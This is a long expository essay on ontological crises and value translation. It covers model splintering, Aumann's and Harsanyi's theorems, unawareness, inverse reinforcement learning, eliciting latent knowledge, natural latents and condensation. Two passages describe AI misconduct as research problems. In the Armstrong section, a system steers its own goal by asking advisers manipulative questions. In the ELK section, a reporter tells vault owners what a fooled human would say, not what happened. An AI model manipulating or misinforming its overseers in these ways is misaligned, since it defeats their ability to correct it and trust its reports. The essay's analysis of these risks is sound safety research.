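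When the network changes, Constantin wants the agent to use the best-fitting map between the old and new sets of concepts, in something like de Blanc's sense. Constantin considers a change good if "the best decision remains the best decision" when the agent translates its new values back into old terms. If the new network only adds concepts to the old one, the old concepts should keep their values.

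Her example is a statistical model that predicts exam scores from facts about the students, and whose goal is to minimise the sum of squared errors. Adding another fact about each student may change the predictions, but a smaller sum of squared errors is still better. The terms of the goal don't change with the ontology, because the goal refers to errors and not to the variables in the model. The example therefore doesn't address ontological crises.

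Keeping the values of the old concepts also doesn't guarantee that the best decision stays the same. Constantin points out that bringing soup to a sick friend counts three times, as soup for a friend, as generosity and as virtue. She welcomes this because it favours things that are good at every level of generality. But suppose that each of these concepts is worth 1, that an evening at the cinema is worth 2.5, and that the agent doesn't yet have the concept of virtue. Bringing soup then scores 2, so the agent prefers the cinema. Once the agent acquires the concept of virtue, bringing soup scores 3 and the agent prefers it, although neither the soup nor the value of any old concept has changed.

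An agent could accept only those changes to its ontology that don't change its choices. Constantin proposes that the agent judge any such change by its present values, which would, for example, stop it from taking a pill that turned it into a sociopath. But she also says that changing one's ontology generally changes one's values, and that nobody could have wanted space exploration before learning that there were other planets. An agent that judged the concept "planet" only by what it already wanted would miss most of the reasons for having it. Constantin acknowledges that she has not yet made her condition precise, so some version of it may rule out the pill but still let the agent adopt the concept of a planet.

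### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong's approach uses examples of what people value, so their wishes do affect the translation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines model splintering as the breakdown of the features or concepts that an agent's goals were built on. One of his examples is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Concept extrapolation means reasonably extending such a concept into the new model.

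His post *Reward splintering for AI design* starts from the idea that most labels describe bundles of features that usually occur together. Happy people, for example, tend to feel content, smile, and say in surveys that they are happy. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 when a person clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" and 0 when the person clicks that they are disappointed. It later adds a feature for whether the person smiled, and finds that smiles matched clicks almost perfectly in its training data. At this point it doesn't matter whether the reward refers to clicks or smiles. Then some people smile and leave without filling in the survey, while others are bored and click at random. The reward has splintered, because both definitions fit the training data but now lead to different behaviour.

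To detect this, Armstrong gives each candidate reward function a weight that is higher the simpler it is and the better it fits the examples. He then compares two quantities. One is the weighted average of what the system could achieve if it pursued each candidate separately, and the other is the most it could achieve on the weighted mixture of them all. Suppose there are just two candidates, each with a weight of 0.5, and three policies with these expected rewards:

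| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pester everyone to finish the survey | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chat and never mention the survey | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chat, then mention the survey once | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each candidate can reach 0.9 when pursued separately, so the average is 0.9. The best policy for the mixture reaches only 0.7. The gap of 0.2 measures how much the choice between clicks and smiles matters, and it would be zero if one policy scored 0.9 on both. When the gap passes some threshold, the system should become more conservative or ask for advice. A conservative system might choose the policy whose worst score is highest, which here means chatting and mentioning the survey once.

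This handles the lamp cases better than de Blanc's procedure. A single example pairing "current" with a reward of 1 would rule out the swapped map. "Visible light" and "any light, including infrared" would both fit the old examples, and if they led to different choices of lamp, the program would have a reason to ask the parents.

Splintering differs slightly from a change of ontology. The system's ontology changed when it added smiles to its features, but the reward was still usable then. The problem arose later, when the system learned that smiles and clicks do not always occur together, which is ordinary learning about features it already had. Armstrong's method therefore covers many ontological crises, as well as some failures in which the agent's concepts stay the same.

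The method relies heavily on simplicity to choose between functions, because countless functions fit any finite set of examples. "Reward clicks, except on the second Tuesday of next March" fits as well as "reward clicks". But how simple a function is depends on the terms available to express it. "Keep the room at 18 degrees" is simple for a system whose features include temperature, but much less simple for one that records only departures from the seasonal average. The new ontology therefore influences how the system extends its old goal, even before anyone gives it advice.

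A system that asks people for advice can choose its own goal by choosing what to ask, if it can predict which reward function each question will lead them to endorse. Armstrong suggests giving the system examples of manipulative and honest questions and having it prefer the honest kind. He accepts that this eventually fails too, because a sufficiently capable system could predict and steer the answers to every question that counts as honest. It would then have to extend its goals by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution. Whether the result would still be what people wanted depends on how well the system had learned from them by then, and nobody could check that by asking it more questions.

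He also explains the harm a mistake could do. Someone might decide that people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, are not "truly" happy. In a description, this would only be a choice about how to define happiness, but as part of a system's goal, it would let the system sacrifice these people's happiness to anything else it wanted.

### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky's rule for recovering from an ontological crisis is to transfer the old concept's value to whatever turns out to play the same role. For example, moving particles play the role of heat when they melt ice. The rule would be easier to apply in general if accurate models of the world tended to share their large-scale concepts, as the theory of natural latents proposes. Arbital also suggests an informal test of asking what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested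 that you should be upset about it.

However, an old concept often had several roles, and each candidate successor may fill only some of them. When someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants stops believing in God, Arbital prefers that they go back to their earlier feelings rather than obey the nearest thing to God. As in the caloric case, this is because their theory depended on a factual mistake. Alice, by contrast, believes in private property and is troubled to learn that property is made of atoms, since her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the publicly owned atmosphere. Her theory never depended on a mistake about atoms, so in Arbital's view she can keep all of it and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms.

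An agent can't always go back to an earlier feeling about what is right. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who are born feeling that "right" means whatever their Hive Queen commands, and who have always believed she knows everything. When they find out that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. Their civilisation could follow one of two very different plans, either obeying a queen who knows a great deal or trying to build one who knows as much as possible.

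Arbital does not settle which moral theories to carry over. Discarding every theory that grew out of a factual mistake could lose something valuable, since the belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. Keeping them all would preserve many that are incoherent or cruel. One suggestion is to let someone look at the results of both methods and reject whichever is horrifying. Arbital objects that an ancient Greek might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little for a glorious death in battle.

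An artificial agent of de Blanc's kind would find it harder than a person to go back to the reasons for its utilities, because the list of utilities is all it has. It had no feelings about light before someone wrote u(lit) = 1, so it would have to find out why the programmers wrote that, with all the difficulties of asking for advice.

Sometimes nothing in the new ontology corresponds to the old concept. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system whose goal is to locate his sister, when he has no sister. A rule that always picked the nearest match would still find somebody, perhaps a cousin. De Blanc's search likewise returns the best map it can find, even if that map is poor. A large remaining mismatch would at least be a warning, but de Blanc does not say how large it must be before the agent should give up on the translation.

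## The assumption that agents share an ontology

Two agents who use different concepts at the same time also face the problem of translation. Most theories of how agents interact avoid this problem by giving all the agents a single state space. The agents may differ in their information, beliefs and wishes, but all of these concern the same list of states. This assumption is often reasonable. Two chess players, for example, share a list of possible positions. But several well-known results can't be stated without a shared state space.

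### Two ways of sorting fruit

Suppose a basket contains red apples, green apples, green pears, lemons and bananas, and a friend is about to pick one fruit. Ann sorts fruit only by colour, so her states are red, green and yellow, with credences 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Ben sorts only by kind, so his states are apple, pear, lemon and banana, with credences 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Question about the fruit | Ann's credence | Ben's credence |
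|---|---|---|
| Is it yellow (for Ben, a lemon or a banana)? | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Is it green? | 0.4 | none |
| Is it an apple? | none | 0.5 |
| Is it a lemon? | none | 0.2 |
| Is it a green apple? | none | none |

Ann and Ben can bet on whether the fruit is yellow. If a ticket costs 35p and pays £1 for a yellow fruit, Ben expects to gain 5p by buying it and Ann expects to gain 5p by selling it. They can also average their credences to get 0.35. Both can express a proposition only if it is a union of Ann's categories and also a union of Ben's. The only propositions that qualify are "yellow", "not yellow" and the trivial ones, which are always true or always false.

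Ann could still offer Ben a ticket on green, and he could trust her to announce the result, but he would have no credence to compare with the price. If she explained that "green" covers all the pears and some of the apples, he could work out that the probability of green lies between 0.1 and 0.6, but his existing credences would not narrow the range further.

Even the bet on yellow requires Ann and Ben to know that her "yellow" covers the same fruit as his "lemon or banana". They could find this out by pointing at fruit and comparing labels, but not by comparing their lists of states.

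### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. A person's prior is the credences they have before they receive any private information. Common knowledge means that both people know something, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

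The model has one set of states, Ω, and one prior, p. Each person's information divides Ω into cells, where a cell is a set of states that the person cannot tell apart. The proof that their credences q₁ and q₂ in an event E are equal has four steps:

1. Let M be the smallest set that contains the true state and is both a union of the first person's cells and a union of the second person's. Anything that is common knowledge is true throughout M.
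2. The first person's credence is common knowledge, so p(E | C) = q₁ for each of that person's cells C inside M. Averaging over these cells gives p(E | M) = q₁.
3. The same reasoning for the second person gives p(E | M) = q₂.
4. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

If the two people have different state spaces, the first step fails. Their cells contain states from different spaces, so no set M is both a union of one person's cells and a union of the other's. Without M, there is no single number p(E | M) for both credences to equal.

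Aumann's model can divide the five sorts of fruit into cells by colour or by kind, but cells represent only what a person cannot see, so they cannot capture Ann's inability to think about kinds. An agent in the model who could see only colours would still use the prior to calculate a credence that a green fruit was an apple, whereas Ann in the example has no such credence.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has criticised Aumann's other assumptions, that people share a prior and have common knowledge. On the podcast AXRP (2020), he said that if the theorem needs a score of 1 on these assumptions, the real world might score 0.3, not 0.99. He still considers the theorem an important starting point, to which researchers should add complications. The assumption of a shared state space is more basic than these, because two people can't have the same prior unless they assign probabilities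 to the same states.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining several people's utilities into one utility function for the group. Each person, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries over a set of outcomes by expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant:

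W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + k.

The proof writes the members' expected utilities for a lottery L as a list, (u₁(L), …, uₙ(L)). The indifference condition implies that W(L) depends only on this list. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so W must be linear in the entries, which makes it a weighted sum. The list exists only if L is a lottery for every member, because a member who doesn't distinguish the outcomes of L has no entry. The members must also agree on the probabilities, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory that Harsanyi used assumes known, objective probabilities, as *What are we assuming about utility functions?* points out.

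Suppose Ann and Ben are buying one fruit to share, weighting their utilities equally. Ann distinguishes fruit only by colour, and rates red at 1, green at 0 and yellow at 0.4. Ben distinguishes fruit only by kind, and rates an apple at 1, a pear at 0.3, a lemon at 0 and a banana at 0.8. A banana is always yellow, so it scores (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. But "apple" has no score, because Ann's rating depends on the colour. An adviser who could distinguish both colour and kind might give a red apple 1 and a green apple 0.5. This assumes that Ann would rate green apples and green pears equally, which she has never considered. She might like one and dislike the other if she learned the difference.

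The assumption that people agree about probabilities is easier to drop than the assumption that they share an ontology. Critch considered a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs, under a plan to which no alternative is better for one person and at least as good for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. Over time, the machine must give more weight to the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes. This requires both people to assign probabilities to the same observations. De Blanc can assume common observations and actions because his two models belong to one agent, whose body determines what it can sense and do. Two agents with different sensors may not have even these in common.

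### What economists prove without the assumption

Economists have studied trade between people who haven't thought of the same possibilities, but Aumann's kind of model cannot represent such people. Let's say Ann is unaware of E if she doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. If she doesn't know E, her cell must include a state in which E is false. That holds whichever state in the cell is the true one, so she knows that she doesn't know E. Therefore, nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

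In *Interactive unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006) credit economists in the 1990s with showing that standard state spaces rule out any non-trivial unawareness. Their model orders many state spaces by how much detail they can express, and maps richer spaces to poorer ones by removing detail. For the fruit basket, the richest space would distinguish all five sorts. Ann's and Ben's spaces would lie below it, and a space containing only "yellow" and "not yellow" would lie below both.

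Each person's beliefs, including beliefs about other people, stay within one of these spaces. Ann can think about what Ben believes, but she can express only his distinction between yellow and not yellow. The model therefore lets people have different ontologies, but the economist who builds it still supplies the richest space and all the maps. It doesn't explain how Ann or Ben could discover the translation.

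Differences in awareness make new kinds of trade possible. For example, a house might be worth £200,000 as things stand. The seller thinks there is an even chance of a new motorway that would reduce its value by £20,000, a possibility that has never occurred to the buyer. The buyer thinks there is an even chance of a new railway station that would increase its value by £20,000, which has never occurred to the seller. The house is therefore worth £190,000 to the seller and £210,000 to the buyer, so both want to trade at £200,000.

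The seller cannot attribute hopes about a station to the buyer, and so imagines a buyer who values the house at exactly £200,000 and is just willing to pay that. The buyer likewise imagines a seller who is just willing to accept that price. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, yet each strictly prefers to trade. The standard theorems against speculative trade rule this out for people with a common prior, because common knowledge that someone is willing to take the other side of a bet should remove any expected gain. *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* (2003), an earlier paper by the same three economists, uses an example to show that mutual unawareness makes such trade possible.

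Their later paper, *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (2013), adds probabilities and proves that part of the standard result still holds. Speculative trade is now possible in some states even when the traders share a common prior, but they cannot have common certainty that they all strictly prefer to trade. Common certainty is defined like common knowledge, with "gives probability 1 to" replacing "knows". The house sale is consistent with this result because each party thinks the other expects to break even.

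The paper also proves a generalised version of Aumann's theorem, which covers only events that both people are aware of, since otherwise one of them would have no credence to compare. If Ann and Ben had a common prior in this sense, they couldn't be commonly certain that her credence in yellow was 0.3 and his was 0.4. They can't agree or disagree about green, because they aren't both aware of it.

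Real buyers and sellers may be more cautious than the ones in these models. People who have been surprised before can infer that they are probably overlooking something now, even if they can't say what it is. A seller who reasoned this way might refuse the £200,000, or at least ask why the buyer was so keen.

### Learning human values in someone else's terms

In many models of value learning, a machine watches what a person does and infers the utility function that would explain it. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a typical version, the machine starts with a probability for each possible utility function U and updates on the person's actions a₁, …, aₙ in states s₁, …, sₙ:

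P(U | actions) ∝ P(U) × P(a₁ | s₁, U) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, U).

The states in this formula come from the machine's ontology, so the formula assumes that the person also thinks in these states and has a utility function over them. If they don't, P(a | s, U) can't be written, because their utilities and choices depend on a different description of the situation.

For example, suppose someone takes leftover antibiotics whenever he has a cold. He has the concept "germs", but doesn't distinguish bacteria, which antibiotics can kill, from viruses, which cause colds and aren't affected by antibiotics. The machine does distinguish them. If it assumes that the man does too, it can explain his behaviour as a mistake or as a liking for antibiotics. Suppose it expects people to choose the action that suits their goals 95 per cent of the time. If he takes antibiotics for five colds in a row, the evidence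 would favour a liking for them over repeated mistakes by 19⁵ to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1. The machine could easily conclude that he likes taking antibiotics, when he only wants to get well.

In a better model, the machine would also infer the man's ontology. It would consider combinations of an ontology, a utility function over it, and a theory of how people choose. One combination would contain undivided "germs" and a wish to get well, which would explain why he takes the pills without giving him strange preferences. But many other combinations would explain it too, and the machine's hypotheses might not include his actual ontology.

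The machine could then use what it has inferred to look for the plan that seems best in the man's own ontology, but this would waste much of what it knows. If his ontology treats an antiviral drug and an antibiotic as interchangeable ways to kill germs, the machine might give him whichever is cheaper. It could instead plan in its own ontology and evaluate each possible history by translating it into the man's terms with a map φ, like de Blanc's map from new states to old ones.

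The second method uses all the machine's knowledge but needs an extremely reliable map. A planner searches for histories with high scores, so if φ translates even one terrible history into an attractive one, the planner may choose it. The map also has to cover concepts such as autonomy, which matter to people but may not help to predict anything. A machine that learned its concepts by making predictions might have no variable for autonomy.

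### Eliciting latent knowledge

People could ask a machine factual questions and evaluate the answers themselves, instead of inferring a whole utility function. The machine would still have to connect their words to its own description of the world. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

In its main example, a program predicts what the cameras in a vault will show if the vault carries out a given plan. The owners want to know whether their diamond will still be there. A thief could deceive them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, but the program may represent the theft in its internal calculations. The owners therefore train a second program, called a reporter, to read these calculations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

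The owners can train the reporter only on cases in which they already know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these. One translates what the predictor has calculated about the diamond, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases in which the owners need help.

Some researchers doubt that any automatic method could find a safe reporter from a finite set of examples. Their argument starts with an "easy set" of cases that people can recognise and always answer correctly. They require the method to find a reporter that never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. These requirements are stronger than they look, because the new cases can be added to the easy set and the method used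 again. If suitable predictors can always be found, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

The conclusion seems too good to be true because people extend their concepts according to what they care about. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule for molecule. Its organs would look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A diamond's owner would not mind the same change. A reporter that had learned the word "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to distinguish reflecting a dog, which affects its health, from moving or rotating it, which does not. The researchers ask how the reporter could learn this distinction if its training examples only answered factual questions. They think the method is probably impossible, but admit they have no formal proof.

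Critics have found several gaps in the argument. Adding new cases forever doesn't guarantee that every case will be covered. For example, a reporter that detects whether an essay is about astrology could be extended to essays with one extra blank space at the end, then two, and so on, without ever reaching an essay about an unfamiliar subject. Small errors would also accumulate. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be about 37 per cent.

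Another objection is that a reporter doesn't need to answer every question. It could call the mirrored dog an unclear case, and the surgeon could choose an operation that left the dog clearly healthy. This makes the task much easier, but the reporter would still have to recognise which unfamiliar cases were unclear.

One critic offers a simpler argument for impossibility. Two possible meanings of a question can agree on every training example but disagree about a new case, and a reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" then has to say "no" in that case. Defenders of the original argument reply that this reasoning would also make it impossible to learn to distinguish cats from dogs. But a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs isn't guaranteed never to make a certain kind of mistake. A finite set of examples can support such a guarantee only with a further assumption about what people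 mean, such as that they mean the simplest thing that fits the examples. The critic's argument is therefore a reason to doubt such guarantees, but not to doubt that a reporter could usually be right.

### Ngo's complaint and the case for idealising

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes treating an agent as a coalition of parts that bargain with one another. In *Coalitional agency*, he gives the example of a medieval believer with completely fixed goals who learns there is no heaven. Like AIXI-atomic, the believer would have to keep acting for the sake of hypothetical worlds that fit the old concepts.

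Ngo has a similar complaint about theories that merge several agents, or several parts of one agent, into a single utility maximiser. Merging them requires first combining their ontologies. He compares this to uniting political factions, which usually means ignoring something that one faction cared about. Suppose one part of an agent devises a clever plan. Another part can't criticise the plan in the plan's own terms, but its rules of thumb indicate that the plan will fail. Ngo wants a procedure in which this objection counts even if nobody can translate it.

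Such procedures exist for some problems. If Ann and Ben want to divide a basket of fruit, Ann can make two piles that she considers equally good, and Ben can choose one. Ann may judge the piles by colour and Ben by kind of fruit. Neither has to understand the other's categories, as long as they agree on which pile is which.

But the result may be wasteful. Suppose the basket contains four red apples and four bananas, and Ann wants only red fruit and Ben only bananas. Ann puts two apples in each pile and doesn't care where the bananas go, so one pile might get three of them. Ben takes that pile, which leaves Ann with two apples and a banana. Both would have done better if Ann had taken all the apples and Ben all the bananas, but they would have had to describe their wishes to each other to see this.

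The usual reply to Ngo is that a shared ontology is a harmless idealisation, because expected utility theory sets a standard for good decisions and need not describe how an agent works inside. An agent can use several incompatible models without any bargaining between them, and a simplified version of AIXI, which has no competing parts, has learned to play a variety of games. Ngo accepts that his coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike in the limit of perfect planning. He compares this limit to Stockfish, a chess program that can ignore the usual principles of good play because it calculates so many moves ahead. He thinks no agent will be able to plan that precisely in the real world until well after AI has become superhuman.

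The assumption would also do little harm if different agents tended to form the same concepts, or if they could teach each other their concepts before negotiating. *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* takes the second approach. It divides reaching agreement into two stages, in which agents first communicate an ontology and then communicate the values they assign to the things in it. On this view, theorems like Harsanyi's apply once the first stage is complete.

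This defence works well for beliefs about things both agents can point to, but less well for values, because learning the other agent's concepts can change what there is to negotiate about. Once Ben has taught Ann to distinguish apples from pears, she has to decide how much she likes green apples, and she can't work this out from her old rating of "green". Her answer may depend on which fruit Ben gives her to taste first.

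## Theories of why different agents might form the same concepts

Different learners often arrive at similar concepts without coordinating. One explanation is that an ontology comes largely from the structure of the world, so agents that study the same part of the world closely will draw much the same distinctions. If so, agents with different histories could usually translate each other's concepts, and an agent that adopted a new ontology would find most of its old concepts in it.

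The way babies learn words is some evidence that different agents form the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. But they also discuss the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Shared experience therefore doesn't guarantee shared concepts, and they look for the extra conditions that would.

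### Natural latents

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between them with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity such as the temperature of a gas. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
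2. Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and both biases are equally likely. Let X₁ be the first ten flips, X₂ the next ten, and Λ the coin's bias. To someone who doesn't know Λ, many heads in X₁ make heads more likely in X₂. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately, since a coin that favours heads could happen to land tails ten times. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one batch. The two possible biases are equally likely, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. One flip reduces it to about 0.47 bits, and ten flips to about 0.003. The bias is therefore a poor natural latent for two single flips but a very good one for two batches of ten.

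Other candidates fail one of the conditions. The exact sequence of the first ten flips mediates, because someone who knows it has nothing left to learn from X₁, but it fails the redundancy test because X₂ does not determine it. A constant, such as the fact that the object is a coin, passes the redundancy test trivially but does not mediate, because it doesn't explain why the batches resemble each other.

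By the main theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that also mediates. Anything that both batches reveal is information they share, and all such information passes through Bob's latent, so his latent must determine it. Bob might describe the coin by its bias and its year of minting, which fixes the bias exactly, or by the exact sequence of the first ten flips, which fixes it almost exactly. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each latent is a function of the other.

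The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each mediates. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, her latent must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions have small errors. When Bob's latent mediates exactly, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given Bob's is at most the sum of her two redundancy errors, or about 0.005 bits for the coin. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. Their redundant variable is the side that came up more often in the first batch. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about that side is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain given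 the bias.

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of the two, though they may disagree about other things. Both latents must also fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. So the theorem still assumes a shared ontology for observations, and uses it to derive a correspondence between the unobserved parts of the two models. It would not have helped Ann and Ben, who had no common description of the fruit.

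The theorem also doesn't give a method for finding the function. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of the first ten flips, it would determine the bias about as well as an ordinary copy, but Alice couldn't read it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Two variables, X₁ and X₂, may have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some fact can be learned with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that fact. Suppose a rainy day follows a rainy day 70 per cent of the time, and a dry day follows a dry day equally often. Nothing about one day's weather can be learned with certainty from the other's, so the two days have no exact natural latent.

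Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations, which should suit a system that can pass only limited information from observations to predictions. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, which should suit a system that can't rely on any one input. These are reasons to expect convergence, but the theorem doesn't show that real learners will converge.

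### Condensation

In his theory of condensation, published in 2025, Sam Eisenstat reaches a similar conclusion by starting from a problem about storage. Abram Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, introduces the theory by contrasting it with Claude Shannon's information theory, where the goal is the shortest record from which someone could reconstruct everything. Looking up one fact in such a record is hard, because the reader usually has to decompress all of it. Eisenstat asks how to organise information when you don't know which parts you will need.

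Demski imagines an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimize is the total length of the notebooks fetched.

Suppose visitors to a lake can ask about the boat trip, the picnic site or both. Visitors who ask about the boat trip learn whether the afternoon will be dry and whether there are seats left. Visitors who ask about the picnic site learn whether the afternoon will be dry and whether they may light fires. If the three facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, each takes 1 bit to record.

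| Way of storing the facts | Cost of the boat question | Cost of the picnic question | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for each question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Separate notebooks for weather, seats and fires | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Information in the answers | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No scheme can use less information than the answers contain. The separate notebooks reach that minimum for every combination of questions, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation, so it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each question. One notebook is about the weather, even though nobody asked about the weather itself. In the theory, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are "latent variables".

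The coin gives a similar result. To answer a question about the first ten flips, the clerk could fetch the bias (1 bit) and a record of the flips written for someone who knows the bias (ten times 0.469 bits), for a total of 5.690 bits. The flips themselves contain 5.687 bits, and the difference of 0.003 bits is the redundancy error calculated above. For a single flip, the clerk would have to fetch 1.469 bits to deliver 1 bit of information. Both theories therefore support the bias as a concept for long batches, but not for single flips.

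Eisenstat proves that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same given variables must have approximately matching latent variables. Demski calls this the comparison theorem, and *Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls it the objectivity theorem. The claim, as *Elementary condensation* (2026) roughly puts it, is that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

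Condensation describes a whole system of concepts, while a natural latent is one variable that represents everything its observables have in common. In the lake example, the system includes the seats and the fires, each of which matters to only one question. Demski believes that natural latents exclude such variables, because natural latents represent information that appears in many places. In condensation, the given variables can be any questions an agent cares about, not just observations, including questions that use concepts it already has. The latent variables may belong to a larger space of possibilities than the given ones, so a new concept need not be definable in terms of the old ones.

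According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to look for what different agents have in common. Demski replies that Eisenstat's mathematics is just as objective, since it gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct. That seems right for a fixed set of questions, but agents with different purposes ask different questions, and the theorem does not cover how their answers compare.

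One of Demski's reservations is that good condensations don't always exist, even approximately. For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the three possible questions are how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of the answers are independent, so a scheme that is perfect for single questions and pairs needs three notebooks of 1 bit each. But the three answers together contain only 2 bits, because any two determine the third.

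Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of cognition. It ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook that takes a thousand years to interpret is as good as one that a clerk can read at a glance. The rules about tags and simultaneous questions also seem artificial to him, and the results depend on them. If the clerk could choose freely what to fetch, the best policy would be to write a separate compressed answer for every possible question and combination of questions, and the shared notebook about the weather would disappear. Penalizing storage might bring it back, because separate answers repeat the same facts. Demski suggests studying the trade-off between storage and retrieval, but this would be a different theory, and Eisenstat's theorem might not hold in it.

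### Water before and after H₂O

Before the 1780s, many chemists believed that water was an element. They then found that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and in 1800 experimenters used an electric current to split it into the two gases. People's predictions about water changed, but it seems natural to say they kept the same concept of water. A theory of shared concepts should explain why.

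Suppose a jar contains either water or spirits, and someone pours two cups from it. Let X₁ be how the first cup behaves when people taste it, heat it, freeze it and stir salt into it, and let X₂ be the same for the second cup. The old latent variable is the kind of liquid in the jar. We can infer it from either cup, and once we know it, observing one cup tells us almost nothing more about the other. These two properties make it an approximate natural latent. The chemist's latent variable, the kind of molecules in the jar, also explains why the cups behave alike. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then implies that the kind of molecules determines the kind of liquid, so H₂O translates as "water".

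The new predictions don't interfere, because the theorem only requires agreement about X₁ and X₂, which don't include experiments with electricity. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to Newton's theory of gravity, whose concepts survive in general relativity where the older theory predicted correctly. A scientist could check today whether a concept is natural over some set of observations, and take a positive result as a sign that the concept will last. But the scientist can't yet know which of today's predictions the next theory will also make.

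Condensation gives a slightly different account. People once asked whether a liquid would freeze overnight, dissolve salt or quench their thirst, and one notebook recording the kind of liquid would help with all of these questions. The chemist adds a question about which gases appear when a current passes through it. The notebook gets another tag and more rules for using it, but it can still contain the single word "water". The concept persists as a variable while more predictions depend on it. However, Eisenstat's theorem only compares condensations of the same questions, so it doesn't show that adding a new question will leave the existing notebooks unchanged.

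Some new questions would require splitting the old category. A chemist who wanted to predict densities precisely would have to distinguish ordinary water from heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Heavy water is about 11 per cent denser and freezes at nearly 4 °C. Neither theory settles whether "water" had always included heavy water, just as neither settles whether "carbon" had included carbon-14. Natural latents give particularly little help with rare cases because their errors are averages. If only one jar in a million contained heavy water, the uncertainty about whether a jar did would average about 0.00002 bits. A translation that handled such jars badly could therefore appear almost perfect, even though the mistake could harm someone who drank only heavy water.

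Here, "the same concept" means that an agent can recover the old variable from the new one in familiar cases. This definition is compatible with Steele and Stefánsson's view that the proposition "this is water" changed when its relations to other propositions changed. Sameness in this sense is enough to preserve a thirsty person's preference for water over spirits, but it does not explain how anyone arrived at the idea of H₂O, since both theories compare finished models.

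### Whether trained networks converge

Researchers can partly test these theories by training many neural networks and comparing their internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of reality, even if one learned from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

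Researchers can measure convergence by giving an image network 1,000 photographs and a language network their captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others closest to it in the image network's internal space. They do the same for each caption in the language network's space, then count how many items the two lists share. Global measures instead compare the pattern of similarities among all the items. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

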